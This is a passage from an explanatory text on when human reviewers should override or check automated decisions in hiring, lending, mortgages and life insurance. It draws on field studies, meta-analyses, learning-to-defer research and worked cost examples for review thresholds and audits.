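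Turnover was the firms' main problem, since the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different places at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers still made every decision, so a recommendation can be valuable even when people are free to ignore it.

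To measure how often managers ignored the ratings, the researchers counted every pair in which a manager hired someone with a lower rating and passed over someone with a higher one. They divided that count by the largest number possible to get an exception rate. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over eight greens for that yellow, which makes eight pairs. The most possible is 30, from hiring three yellows and passing over all ten greens, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average in the study was 22%.

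Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

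Managers didn't make exceptions at random, and a high exception rate could reflect bad luck. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. This is less likely when there are at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the researchers found the same pattern in those cases.

They also compared individual applicants. Some greens got a job there a month or more after a manager had passed them over. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. The gap was clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds hired first and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

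The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. In that group, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people, so they don't seem to have been giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. This is fairly strong evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes. It doesn't show that a ban on overrides would have been best, because some managers may have had good reasons that don't show up in the averages.

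### Lenders who adjusted a credit score

The evidence from business credit is more favourable to human judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information.

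Lenders in both groups could already depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the trial compared more discretion with less. Departures from the recommended limit grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

The reduction in credit risk came entirely from customers about whom the software had little information, namely private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that were on social media.

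When several lenders were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but more future orders. The lenders may have accepted more risk to win business, which would register as an error in a model trained only to predict late payment. An override log should therefore separate commercial reasons from doubts about the score.

Three months is a short time in lending, and trade credit limits differ from consumer loans. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board, though random assignment makes that less of a concern.

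The studies differ in what the decision-makers knew. A supplier deals with a customer regularly and may see the customer's orders fall before any credit bureau does. The hiring managers had a résumé and an interview, and they generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their impressions were right. Private information seems to improve decisions much more when it consists of facts the software lacks than when it is an impression of someone the software has already assessed.

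A loan officer who overrides the recommendation on the bakery because of the roadworks is more like the supplier, while one who does so because the baker seems unconvincing is more like the hiring managers. A lender could start by accepting overrides for either reason, then use its log to check whether those based on an officer's impression of the applicant improve decisions.

### Whether people and software do better together

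Many organisations assume that a person with software must do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared. A positive number means the combination did better.

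| Combination compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but when the AI alone was more accurate than they were, people with its advice usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people with the AI's advice reached only 69%. In the same experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

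The results varied widely between experiments, and many took place online with participants who had no professional experience of the task. Choosing the better of two scores after the fact also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because that score may be partly due to luck. But the losses were clearest for choices between fixed options, such as approving or refusing, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the recommendation stage. Explanations and confidence levels, which vendors often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference.

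More capable AI hasn't changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the studies differed in too many other ways to establish that either factor caused the improvement.

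A lender that tests only whether its officers do better with advice will therefore probably find that they do. It also has to measure the software alone, because the more important question is whether the software does better without the officers. In the US car loan experiment, the software earned more than the underwriters did, and these reviews suggest that human overrides would cost money in that situation.

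The lender might do better by combining the two judgments differently. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Pooling the answers of people and AI systems gave more accurate diagnoses than either produced alone, because their different mistakes tended to cancel out. The lender could average the officer's estimate with the software's, using weights based on past loans. This works only if the officer records an estimate before seeing the score.

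### Whether reviewers correct biased advice

Employers often cite human review as protection against discrimination by software. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* mentions survey data in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this protection by asking 528 people to choose between job applicants. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to HRD. When the AI moderately favoured one group, participants favoured it too. When the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

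People working alone had no preference between the groups, so the applicants were presumably about equally good. Participants who followed the AI would then have seen no drop in the quality of the applicants they chose. A recruiter who accepts one defensible recommendation after another may not notice that nearly all of them favour the same group. Reviewing individual cases is therefore a poor way for an employer to detect bias, which shows up in totals and matched tests.

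In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people were much less willing to follow AI, but the bias still affected their decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of real people. The job applicants had done timed sums, and the loan applicants had decided how much of some borrowed money to give back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

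Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's.

Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. But the AI's ratings still changed which applicants succeeded. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI didn't reduce the professionals' existing nationality bias.

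Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. That probably overstates what real software could offer, because the researchers had trained the AI on the same pool of applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low compliance as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The professionals often overrode the AI but did not single out the biased advice, so frequent overrides are not necessarily a sign of good oversight. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

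### Reviewers who add information

Other professionals have used software's advice well. The clearest case is child protection in one US county, where social workers decided which reported families to investigate. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly chose the families for which the workers could see a risk score based on past records. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the workers investigated no more families overall.

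The workers considered more than the score when choosing which children to investigate. They knew what the latest caller had alleged, which the score left out, and they discussed each family in a team of about five. The researchers estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have, but the estimate comes from a simulation, because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

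Experts can resist arbitrary advice, as a study of university admissions officers found. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. A more favourable score didn't noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers evidently weren't copying the score, but the result doesn't show that their own judgments were better.

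In courts, advice from software has had a small effect on average. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of risk scores for judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, and their error rates were no different from those in cases without a score.

But averages can hide differences between individual judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave.

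A lender that wanted to let only its best officers override the software would have trouble identifying them. Suppose an officer makes 50 overrides in a year, of which 30 improve the decision and 20 are mistakes. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in ten, so in a team of twenty, two officers could be expected to match that record by luck. The lender can get a larger sample by grouping the whole team's overrides by reason. If overrides based on a fact missing from the file usually improve decisions, and those based on weighing the same facts differently don't, the lender can keep allowing the first kind and stop allowing the second.

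## Second stage: a person reviews only the exceptions

Once a lender knows which overrides improve decisions, it can stop sending officers the files on which they add nothing. At the exception stage, a sorting rule picks out the files that officers still see, for reasons such as these:

- The score is close to the approval line, so a small error in it would change the decision.
- Information is missing or contradictory, as when declared income doesn't match the bank statements.
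- The applicant is unlike the past borrowers from whom the software learned.
- The loan is large, so a mistake would be expensive.
- The software would refuse the applicant.

Officers can often resolve a contradiction by getting new information, but they can rarely resolve a borderline score that way. Large loans and refusals go to an officer even when the software is probably right, because a mistake would be serious.

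Together, these reasons for review can cover most applications. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants and reviews every refusal, its officers must review 30% of the files before it adds any borderline approvals. The lender needs a way to tell which reviews are worth the officers' time.

### Where to draw the lines

An invented US lender gains $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,400 on each default. If *g* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* an applicant's chance of default, the calculation behind the bakery lender's 11% cutoff makes approval profitable when

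*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*) = 600 / 6,000 = 10%

Software that follows this rule without human review will still approve some people who default and refuse some who would have repaid.

The standard rule for when to hand over a case comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern recognition systems. Under this rule, a system should hand over a case when the expected penalty for deciding it is at least as high as the penalty for handing it over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which every mistake has a penalty of 1. If handing over has a penalty of 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and hands over the rest.

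Lending is more complicated because a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer and loan officers make mistakes too. Suppose a review costs $60 and removes 20% of the expected loss from mistakes.

Below the 10% line, the software approves, and the expected loss from a mistake is $5,400 × *p*. Review pays if 20% of that loss is more than $60, which is true when *p* is above 5.6%. Above the line, the software refuses, and the expected loss is the missed profit, $600 × (1 − *p*). Review pays if 20% of that loss is more than $60, which is true when *p* is below 50%. The lender should therefore send officers the applicants whose *p* is between 5.6% and 50%.

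| Chance of default | Software's decision | Expected loss from mistakes | Net gain if review removes 20% | Net gain if review removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Approve | $162 | −$28 | −$44 |
| 6% | Approve | $324 | $5 | −$28 |
| 10% | Either | $540 | $48 | −$6 |
| 20% | Refuse | $480 | $36 | −$12 |
| 40% | Refuse | $360 | $12 | −$24 |
| 60% | Refuse | $240 | −$12 | −$36 |

If review removes only 10% of the expected loss, it costs more than it saves for every applicant. Even at the approval line, where mistakes cost the most, it saves $54 and costs $60. If officers never made mistakes, the lender should send them everyone between 1.1% and 90%.

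The band extends much further above the approval line than below it because, as risk rises, the expected loss from approving someone grows much faster than the expected loss from refusing them shrinks. The bakery's lender, which reviews applicants between 8% and 20%, may have overlooked this. If 8% is the right lower limit, the same calculation with its £500 gain and £4,000 loss gives an upper limit of 36%, unless its officers are worse at spotting wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals.

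The calculation also supports sending large loans to a loan officer. If the gain and the loss were both ten times as large, a $60 review that removed 20% of the expected loss would be worth its cost for every applicant whose chance of default is between 0.6% and 95%.

This calculation doesn't support reviewing every refusal of an ordinary loan, since above 50% the lender spends more than it saves. But it leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant. A lender that reviews all its refusals accepts a small loss to protect applicants. That may well be right, but the lender should still check that the reviews correct some mistakes.

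### Measuring the reviewer on these cases

A few decisions make the difference between removing 10% of the loss and removing 20%. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 10% chance of default. If the lender approved them all, about 100 would default, costing it $540,000. Instead, an officer reads the files, at a cost of $60,000, and refuses 120 people.

| Officer | Refused who would have defaulted | Refused who would have repaid | Net saving | Saving after cost of review |
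|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12 | 108 | $0 | −$60,000 |
| Removes 10% of loss | 21 | 99 | $54,000 | −$6,000 |
| Removes 20% of loss | 30 | 90 | $108,000 | $48,000 |

The officer whose reviews are worth paying for catches only nine more defaulters per thousand files than the one whose reviews aren't. The lender can't infer a difference that small from years of experience or a good record on ordinary loans, so it has to measure how officers do on the cases it will send them.

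This is hard because even if the lender approved all 120 people anyway to see who repaid, the margin of error on their default rate would be about 7 points. The officer who removes 10% of the loss refuses people with a default rate of 17.5%, and the officer who removes 20% refuses people with a rate of 25%, so the lender would barely be able to tell the two officers apart. It will probably need to combine results from several officers and several months.

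### Training software to defer to a particular reviewer

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for referring a case to a person, but the right penalty depends on how accurate that person is on that kind of case. Suppose software is 70% sure of its answer on a restaurant's application, and officers are right about such applications 65% of the time. On a farm's application, the software is 90% sure and officers are right 95% of the time. A rule that refers uncertain cases would send the restaurant's application to an officer and let the software decide the farm's. If all mistakes are equally serious and the officer's time is ignored, it should do the reverse.

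*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", which means training a model to take the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. In one example, a model is bad at detecting an unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues also argued that a model should defer less often to a reviewer on cases from a group the reviewer is biased against. But a lender that did this directly would be sorting applicants by race or sex. Real records of people's decisions were hard to obtain, so they tested the method with simulated reviewers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. The model and reviewer together became more accurate, fairer or both.

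Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also found a reason to train the model and the sorting rule together. Suppose officers are excellent at judging shops, which make up most applications, and poor at judging farms. A simple model trained on both may fit neither well. If the officers will handle the shops anyway, it is better to fit the model mainly to farms, even though this makes it worse at shops.

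The clearest example of the possible gains comes from medicine. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for damage from diabetes. Doctors made mistakes on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on about 4%. With the best division of images between them, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

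Part of the gain came from giving doctors the images that the algorithm was likely to get wrong. The rest came from using the time the algorithm saved to have several doctors look at each remaining image. Doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of images, so a hospital that sent them the hardest fifth would probably have sent many that the algorithm judged more accurately than they did. Raghu and colleagues got the best results by predicting the doctors' errors and the algorithm's errors separately, but sorting by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation.

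They could do this because a panel of doctors had agreed on the right answer for every test image. A lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its loan officers also leave, and a rule trained on one officer's habits may not suit the next. Newer methods, such as those in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), choose among several experts, but they need even more data about what each expert is good at.

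Most lenders would do better to start with a simpler version. They can group referred files by reason, as they did with overrides, and stop referring the groups where the improvement from review is worth less than the review costs.

### How US mortgage lenders automated approvals

The largest example of the exception stage is US mortgage lending. Before the 1990s, underwriters worked from "knockout rules", such as a cap on the borrower's monthly payments relative to income. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen) describes the decision as easy when an application met every rule. When it failed one, underwriters judged for themselves whether, say, a large down payment made up for a low income. They had little chance to learn whether they were right, because mortgage defaults are rare and each underwriter saw only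 a few.

Some lenders tried to copy this judgment. In 1993 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced a system whose rules were based on watching its expert underwriters. The company wanted each employee to handle more loans and wasn't trying to change who got a loan.

Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, which lenders began testing in 1994, used new rules estimated from the performance of past loans. Fannie Mae, the other big buyer of mortgages, released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time, but at first it mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines. Fannie Mae adopted rules similar to Freddie Mac's around 1997. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), a Dallas Fed working paper revised in 2026, uses the difference between the two companies' approaches to study the effects of automation.

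A "caution" rating from Loan Prospector (or "refer", for government-backed loans) sent the application to an underwriter, who could still find it eligible. The system could accept a loan by itself but couldn't reject one. Some lenders ran every application through one of the two systems, including loans they didn't plan to sell to either company, and had underwriters read only those the system didn't accept.

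The new rules mattered most for people with high debts relative to income. Manual guidelines typically limited debt payments to 36% of income, with some discretion, while Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72% if they had strengths such as excellent credit or large savings. A 1996 article quoted by Foote and colleagues describes a self-employed woman in Georgia earning $19,000 a year who wanted to buy a $105,500 home. Many lenders would have refused her because the payments would take nearly 45% of her income, but automated underwriting approved her in three days.

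Lenders were slow to adopt the systems. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either one. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." The systems also didn't connect well with lenders' other software. Neither company accepted the other's approvals, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both.

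Use rose sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates led many homeowners to refinance. In earlier booms, lenders had needed to hire many underwriters quickly. The share of Fannie Mae's purchases processed through its own system rose from 9% in 1997 to 56% in 2000, according to its annual reports. By 2001 both companies' shares had levelled off at around 60%, partly because the companies let some large lenders use other systems.

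### What changed besides speed

Only one of the systems had new rules at first, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of automation from the effect of the new rules. Lenders chose a system based mainly on which company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that the more aggressive lenders all picked Loan Prospector. The table compares early users of each system with similar lenders that used neither.

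| | Loan Prospector | Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at first | New statistical rules | Existing manual rules |
| Time from application to closing | 3.6 days shorter | 3.0 days shorter |
| Time from application to refusal | 11 days shorter | 6 days shorter |
| Effect on local house prices, 1993 to 1996 | Up 1.5% | No significant effect |

The price effect applies to an area where early users' market share was one standard deviation higher. The researchers estimated 1.8% when they compared the two systems' users directly.

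Both systems saved a few days, but only Loan Prospector, which had new rules, changed lending much. The share of home loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose about 2 percentage points more at its early users than at Desktop Underwriter's, an increase of nearly a tenth on the average share of 22%. The increase occurred at all income levels, but it was close to zero for government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which still had to meet other rules. A general boom in lending at these firms is therefore an unlikely explanation.

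The study doesn't measure defaults, so it can't show whether the larger loans were mistakes. Each loan may have been sensible on its own. Foote and colleagues report that the ratio of payments to income added little to predictions of default, and in Freddie Mac's own comparison, the software had picked safer loans than underwriters did. But if many lenders relax the same limit, buyers can bid more for the same houses, and prices rise. A lender testing its software on its own loans wouldn't see this effect on prices.

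The national effect is much less certain. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that adoption of the two systems could account for a 16% rise in US house prices between 1993 and 2005, but they assume that later adopters had the same effect as early ones and that local effects add up to a national one. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, the first version of their paper, estimated an 18% increase in large loans relative to income, nearly double the figure in the later version, and attributed more than half of house price growth between 1993 and 2002 to the new rules. Foote and colleagues disagree that looser rules drove the boom of the 2000s. They think people borrowed more because they expected prices to keep rising.

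Using the same software also exposes lenders to the same risks. When thousands of underwriters apply guidelines with some discretion, their mistakes partly cancel out, but when many lenders use one system, a change to its rules affects all of them at once. In 2023 lenders used the two companies' systems for about two-thirds of new US mortgages. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in two counties moved together more closely after different lenders in those counties adopted Loan Prospector. The correlation rose by about 1 percentage point for a one-standard-deviation increase in the counties' connection through the software. They also describe a 27-point rise, but that would require a connection about 25 times as large, so the smaller figure is a better guide.

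### The cost of being an exception

The savings from automation go mainly to people whose files are easy to assess. In *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, Passmore and Sparks (1997) expected automated underwriting to cut the cost of processing low-risk borrowers, but not necessarily high-risk ones. In *AU, Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination*, Feldman (1996) warned that borrowers in the "gray" area could end up paying more, because they alone might bear the fixed costs of human underwriting.

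Suppose a lender spends $300,000 a year on training, managing and equipping its underwriters, regardless of how many files they review. That is $30 per file if they review 10,000 files a year, but $150 if they review only 2,000. These fixed costs affect whether the lender can afford to keep a review team at all, but not whether one more review is worthwhile.

Exceptions also take longer. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that in 2018 and 2019, mortgages that an automated system approved closed nearly 4 days sooner than those underwritten without one. Mortgages that the system didn't approve, but the lender eventually made, closed 6 days later. Harder cases would probably have taken longer anyway, so the extra review probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

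### Too many files for the reviewers

Suppose a lender receives 600 applications a day and refers 20% of them, or 120, to five officers who each read 24. If applications double, the officers receive 240 a day under the same rule. The lender can let the backlog grow by 120 files a day, or the officers can spend ten minutes on each file instead of twenty.

A rushed review can still be worth doing. A ten-minute review that costs $30 and removes 10% of the expected loss is worth doing for the same applicants as a $60 review that removes 20%, though it saves half as much per applicant. But if the shorter review removes only 5%, it isn't worth doing for any applicant. Officers under pressure may also be more prone to automation bias.

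A better response is to keep the reviews at twenty minutes and give officers the 120 files where review would help most. Researchers have begun building workload limits into the sorting rule. For example, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how cases are distributed among experts.

Hiring more reviewers may be difficult by then. In National Mortgage News' *Improving underwriting will mean making inclusive automated models*, an industry executive says that few good manual underwriters are left, and the article adds that many younger underwriters have only worked with automated systems. Lenders can preserve some manual underwriting skill by regularly giving officers ordinary files as well as exceptions.

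### Sending people the wrong cases

In the US car loan experiment, underwriters did worst compared with software on complicated files, even though these seem to need a person. Complexity is a good reason to refer a file to a person only if the lender has found that its own officers handle complex files better than the software does.

The opposite problem is a file that should go to an officer but doesn't, because the software gives it a confident score. Every rule based on scores depends on the scores being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Separate thresholds can help with errors the lender knows about, but not with a type of applicant the lender has never seen.

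An ordinary accuracy check can easily miss such applicants. Suppose software gives 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default. The estimate is correct for 980 of them, but the other 20 run a new kind of business, and their true chance is 30%. About 35 borrowers will default instead of the expected 30, a difference that could easily be random variation. If the new business becomes popular, the next 1,000 might include 300 such borrowers, and about 111 would default.

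The lender therefore needs a sorting rule based on the application as well as the score. For example, it could send an application to a reviewer when the applicant resembles fewer than 50 past borrowers. That wouldn't have been enough in the pandemic, when even applicants who resembled many past borrowers faced conditions those borrowers hadn't. Someone also has to be able to widen the band of scores sent for review, for all applicants, when the economy changes suddenly.

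False information can produce a confident score too. Zhao's *Underwriting* describes how mortgage brokers and lenders in the early 2000s inflated borrowers' incomes and home values to get approvals from automated systems. A borrower with an invented salary may look like an ideal routine case. Checking documents only when they contradict each other won't catch a borrower whose false documents all agree, so officers should also verify a random sample of the files the software approves.

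### Moving the thresholds to clear a backlog

The quickest way to shorten a review queue is to change which applications go into it. Suppose the lender that reviews everyone between 5.6% and 50% has to reduce its officers' workload. If it stops reviewing applicants between 40% and 50%, it gives up at most $12 a file. If it stops reviewing those between 10% and 20%, it gives up $36 to $48 a file. A manager who wants to clear the queue quickly may choose the second group simply because it contains more files.

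The software then refuses all those applicants, including the ones officers would have approved. The queue disappears, the default rate doesn't rise, and nobody sees the good borrowers the lender has turned away. Approving more people automatically would at least produce defaults that someone might notice a year later. Because the benefits are immediate and the harm is hidden or delayed, a temporary change can easily become permanent.

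A lender can guard against this by deciding in advance which files officers will stop reviewing first when they have too many, based on how much review improves decisions in each group. Anyone who changes a threshold should record the reason and an end date, after which the old threshold returns automatically. Keeping the new threshold permanently gives the software authority over more decisions, so the lender needs the same evidence of accuracy as when it first automated the routine files.

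## Third stage: the automated decision stands unless someone intervenes

At the default stage there is no review queue, so the organisation has to find mistakes after they have taken effect. US life insurers have worked this way for more than ten years.

Traditionally, an applicant for life insurance gave blood and urine samples, had a medical exam and waited for an underwriter to choose a risk class. In accelerated underwriting, the insurer skips the tests for applicants whose answers and records, such as past prescriptions, suggest they are healthy. Everyone else still goes through the full process. The automated decision therefore stands by default only for accelerated applicants, whose policies can start without an underwriter reading the file.

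*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) dates the first programmes to 2012 and most of them to 2017 or 2018. The programmes' customers are disproportionately young and healthy, so few have died. SCOR, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), cites an estimate that a programme needs two to ten years, or longer, before its death records are informative. Until then, insurers check whether the software put people in the right risk class.

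### Random holdouts

In an invented example, a 42-year-old teacher applies for $500,000 of cover. The insurer tests its software on him as follows:

1. The software checks his answers and prescription records and puts him in the best non-smoker class.
2. Before he gets an offer, a random draw selects him for the holdout.
3. He gives blood and urine and has a medical exam, and an underwriter chooses a class from the full evidence.
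4. The insurer offers him the underwriter's class. It records both classes and the reason for any difference.

The insurer then counts how often each pair of classes occurs. The resulting table, called a confusion matrix, shows, for example, how many people the software accepted as non-smokers even though their blood contained traces of nicotine.

The insurer should draw the sample after the software has made its decision, as Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends. If the insurer draws it earlier, the sample will include some people who would have gone to an underwriter anyway, and their results don't help assess the decisions the software makes alone.

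Insurers typically hold out 5% to 10% of eligible applicants, according to SCOR, but the number of cases matters more than the percentage. Munich Re suggests several hundred to 1,000 a year. If the underwriter and the software agree on 80% of cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 8 points with 100.

Holdouts provide little direct protection, since a 5% holdout stops only about one bad decision in twenty. They are useful for what the insurer learns, but Munich Re complains that some insurers put customers through the tests without using the results to improve their rules.

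Holdouts tend to understate the error rate because applicants with something to hide can withdraw. Seeman and Herzog cite an average withdrawal rate of 10%. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 people for a holdout and 100 withdraw. If 45 of the remaining 900 were seriously misclassified, the measured error rate is 5%. But if 30 of the 100 who withdrew were also seriously misclassified, the true rate is 7.5%.

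The prospect of a blood test also makes applicants answer more honestly. If an insurer drops its holdouts after measuring a low error rate, applicants may become less honest and the error rate may rise.

### Post-issue audits

A post-issue audit begins after the policy has started:

1. The insurer draws a random sample of accelerated policies.
2. It asks each customer's doctor for a statement, or orders an electronic health record.
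3. An underwriter works out which class the customer should have been in.
4. The insurer compares that class with the software's. If the customer hid something important, it may be able to cancel the policy.

Customers can't avoid the audit by withdrawing their application, and medical records can reveal past illnesses that a blood test misses. In *Accelerated Underwriting* (2019), Pickett and Holt of the reinsurer RGA describe an applicant who knows of a health problem but avoids seeing a doctor until the policy has started. A later check of prescriptions may expose this.

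However, doctors rarely test for nicotine and may not know that a patient smokes. Some customers have no regular doctor, and some requests go unanswered, so the completed audits may overrepresent people who see doctors often. Insurers usually design these audits to find reasons for a higher premium, so the audits seldom reveal that the software was too strict.

### What 33,000 audits found

Seeman and Herzog work for Munich Re, another reinsurer. They collected random audits of more than 33,000 people who applied through 30 US programmes from 2013 to 2023. Some figures in the table come from Munich Re's follow-up article, *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*.

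| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 16 | 18 |
| Same class as the software | 77% | 86% |
| Extra expected mortality | 12% | 15% |
| Better at finding | Smoking, high cholesterol | Undisclosed illness, substance use |

Across both methods, 81% of people were in the class the software had chosen. The remaining errors raise expected mortality by 12%. If an insurer would expect death claims worth $100 million today from fully underwritten customers, it should expect $112 million with these errors. Munich Re calculated the 12% from the difference in classes and its own mortality assumptions, so it is a forecast, not a count of deaths.

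Post-issue audits agreed with the software more often than holdouts did, but they implied higher losses because the errors they found were more serious. Many holdout errors were differences of one or two classes. Holdouts were also nine times as likely to show that the software had been too strict, and those cases reduce the expected loss. An insurer that tracked only the share of matching classes would wrongly conclude that holdouts had found the costlier mistakes.

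Two underwriters can put the same person in different classes, so 81% agreement doesn't mean 81% accuracy. The study doesn't report how often underwriters disagree, and part of the other 19% may be ordinary variation between them. A positive nicotine test is harder to explain that way. In the audits, 40% of tobacco users, or about 560 of 1,400, hadn't disclosed their habit. They made up just under 2% of everyone audited. The true number is probably higher, because post-issue audits easily miss smokers.

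Extra expected mortality rose over the years. Part of the increase came from new programmes joining the study, but among programmes with several years of data, more got worse than got better. Seeman and Herzog suggest that insurers improved their rules, but that more people with something to hide applied once they learned they could avoid the tests. Undisclosed smoking also rose overall, although it fell in about as many programmes as it rose in.

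Errors were costlier for men and older applicants, and less costly for larger policies. Insurers may ask for more data on large policies and have an underwriter review more of them, which would support human review. But people who buy large policies also differ in other ways.

Munich Re has a commercial interest in these results. It takes on part of the insurers' risk, so it benefits when they monitor their programmes closely, and it offers tools and advice for doing so. This is a reason to treat its recommendations with caution. It is a much weaker reason to think Munich Re exaggerated the errors, because a reinsurer loses money if it misjudges mortality. However, the insurers that supplied data may not be typical.

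The follow-up article found that wrong information about height and weight was the most common cause of error, though it usually had a small effect. Munich Re recommends checking electronic health records before making an offer instead of only in audits. In its test on more than 800 old applications, the records raised the share of applicants who could get an immediate decision from 68% to 79%. They also led to refusals (4%) and referrals to an underwriter (8%) for applicants who would previously have received an immediate offer. Munich Re thinks checking the records first might bring mortality back to the level of full underwriting. That is plausible, but the test compared underwriters' assessments and did not measure deaths.

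### Starting with every case

Seeman and Herzog advise insurers to audit a large share of cases at first, even 100% in a pilot, and to reduce that share once they are comfortable with the results. The main advantage of starting high is that audits accumulate faster. A pilot that issues 200 policies a month produces 120 audits a year if the insurer checks 5% of them, and 2,400 if it checks them all.

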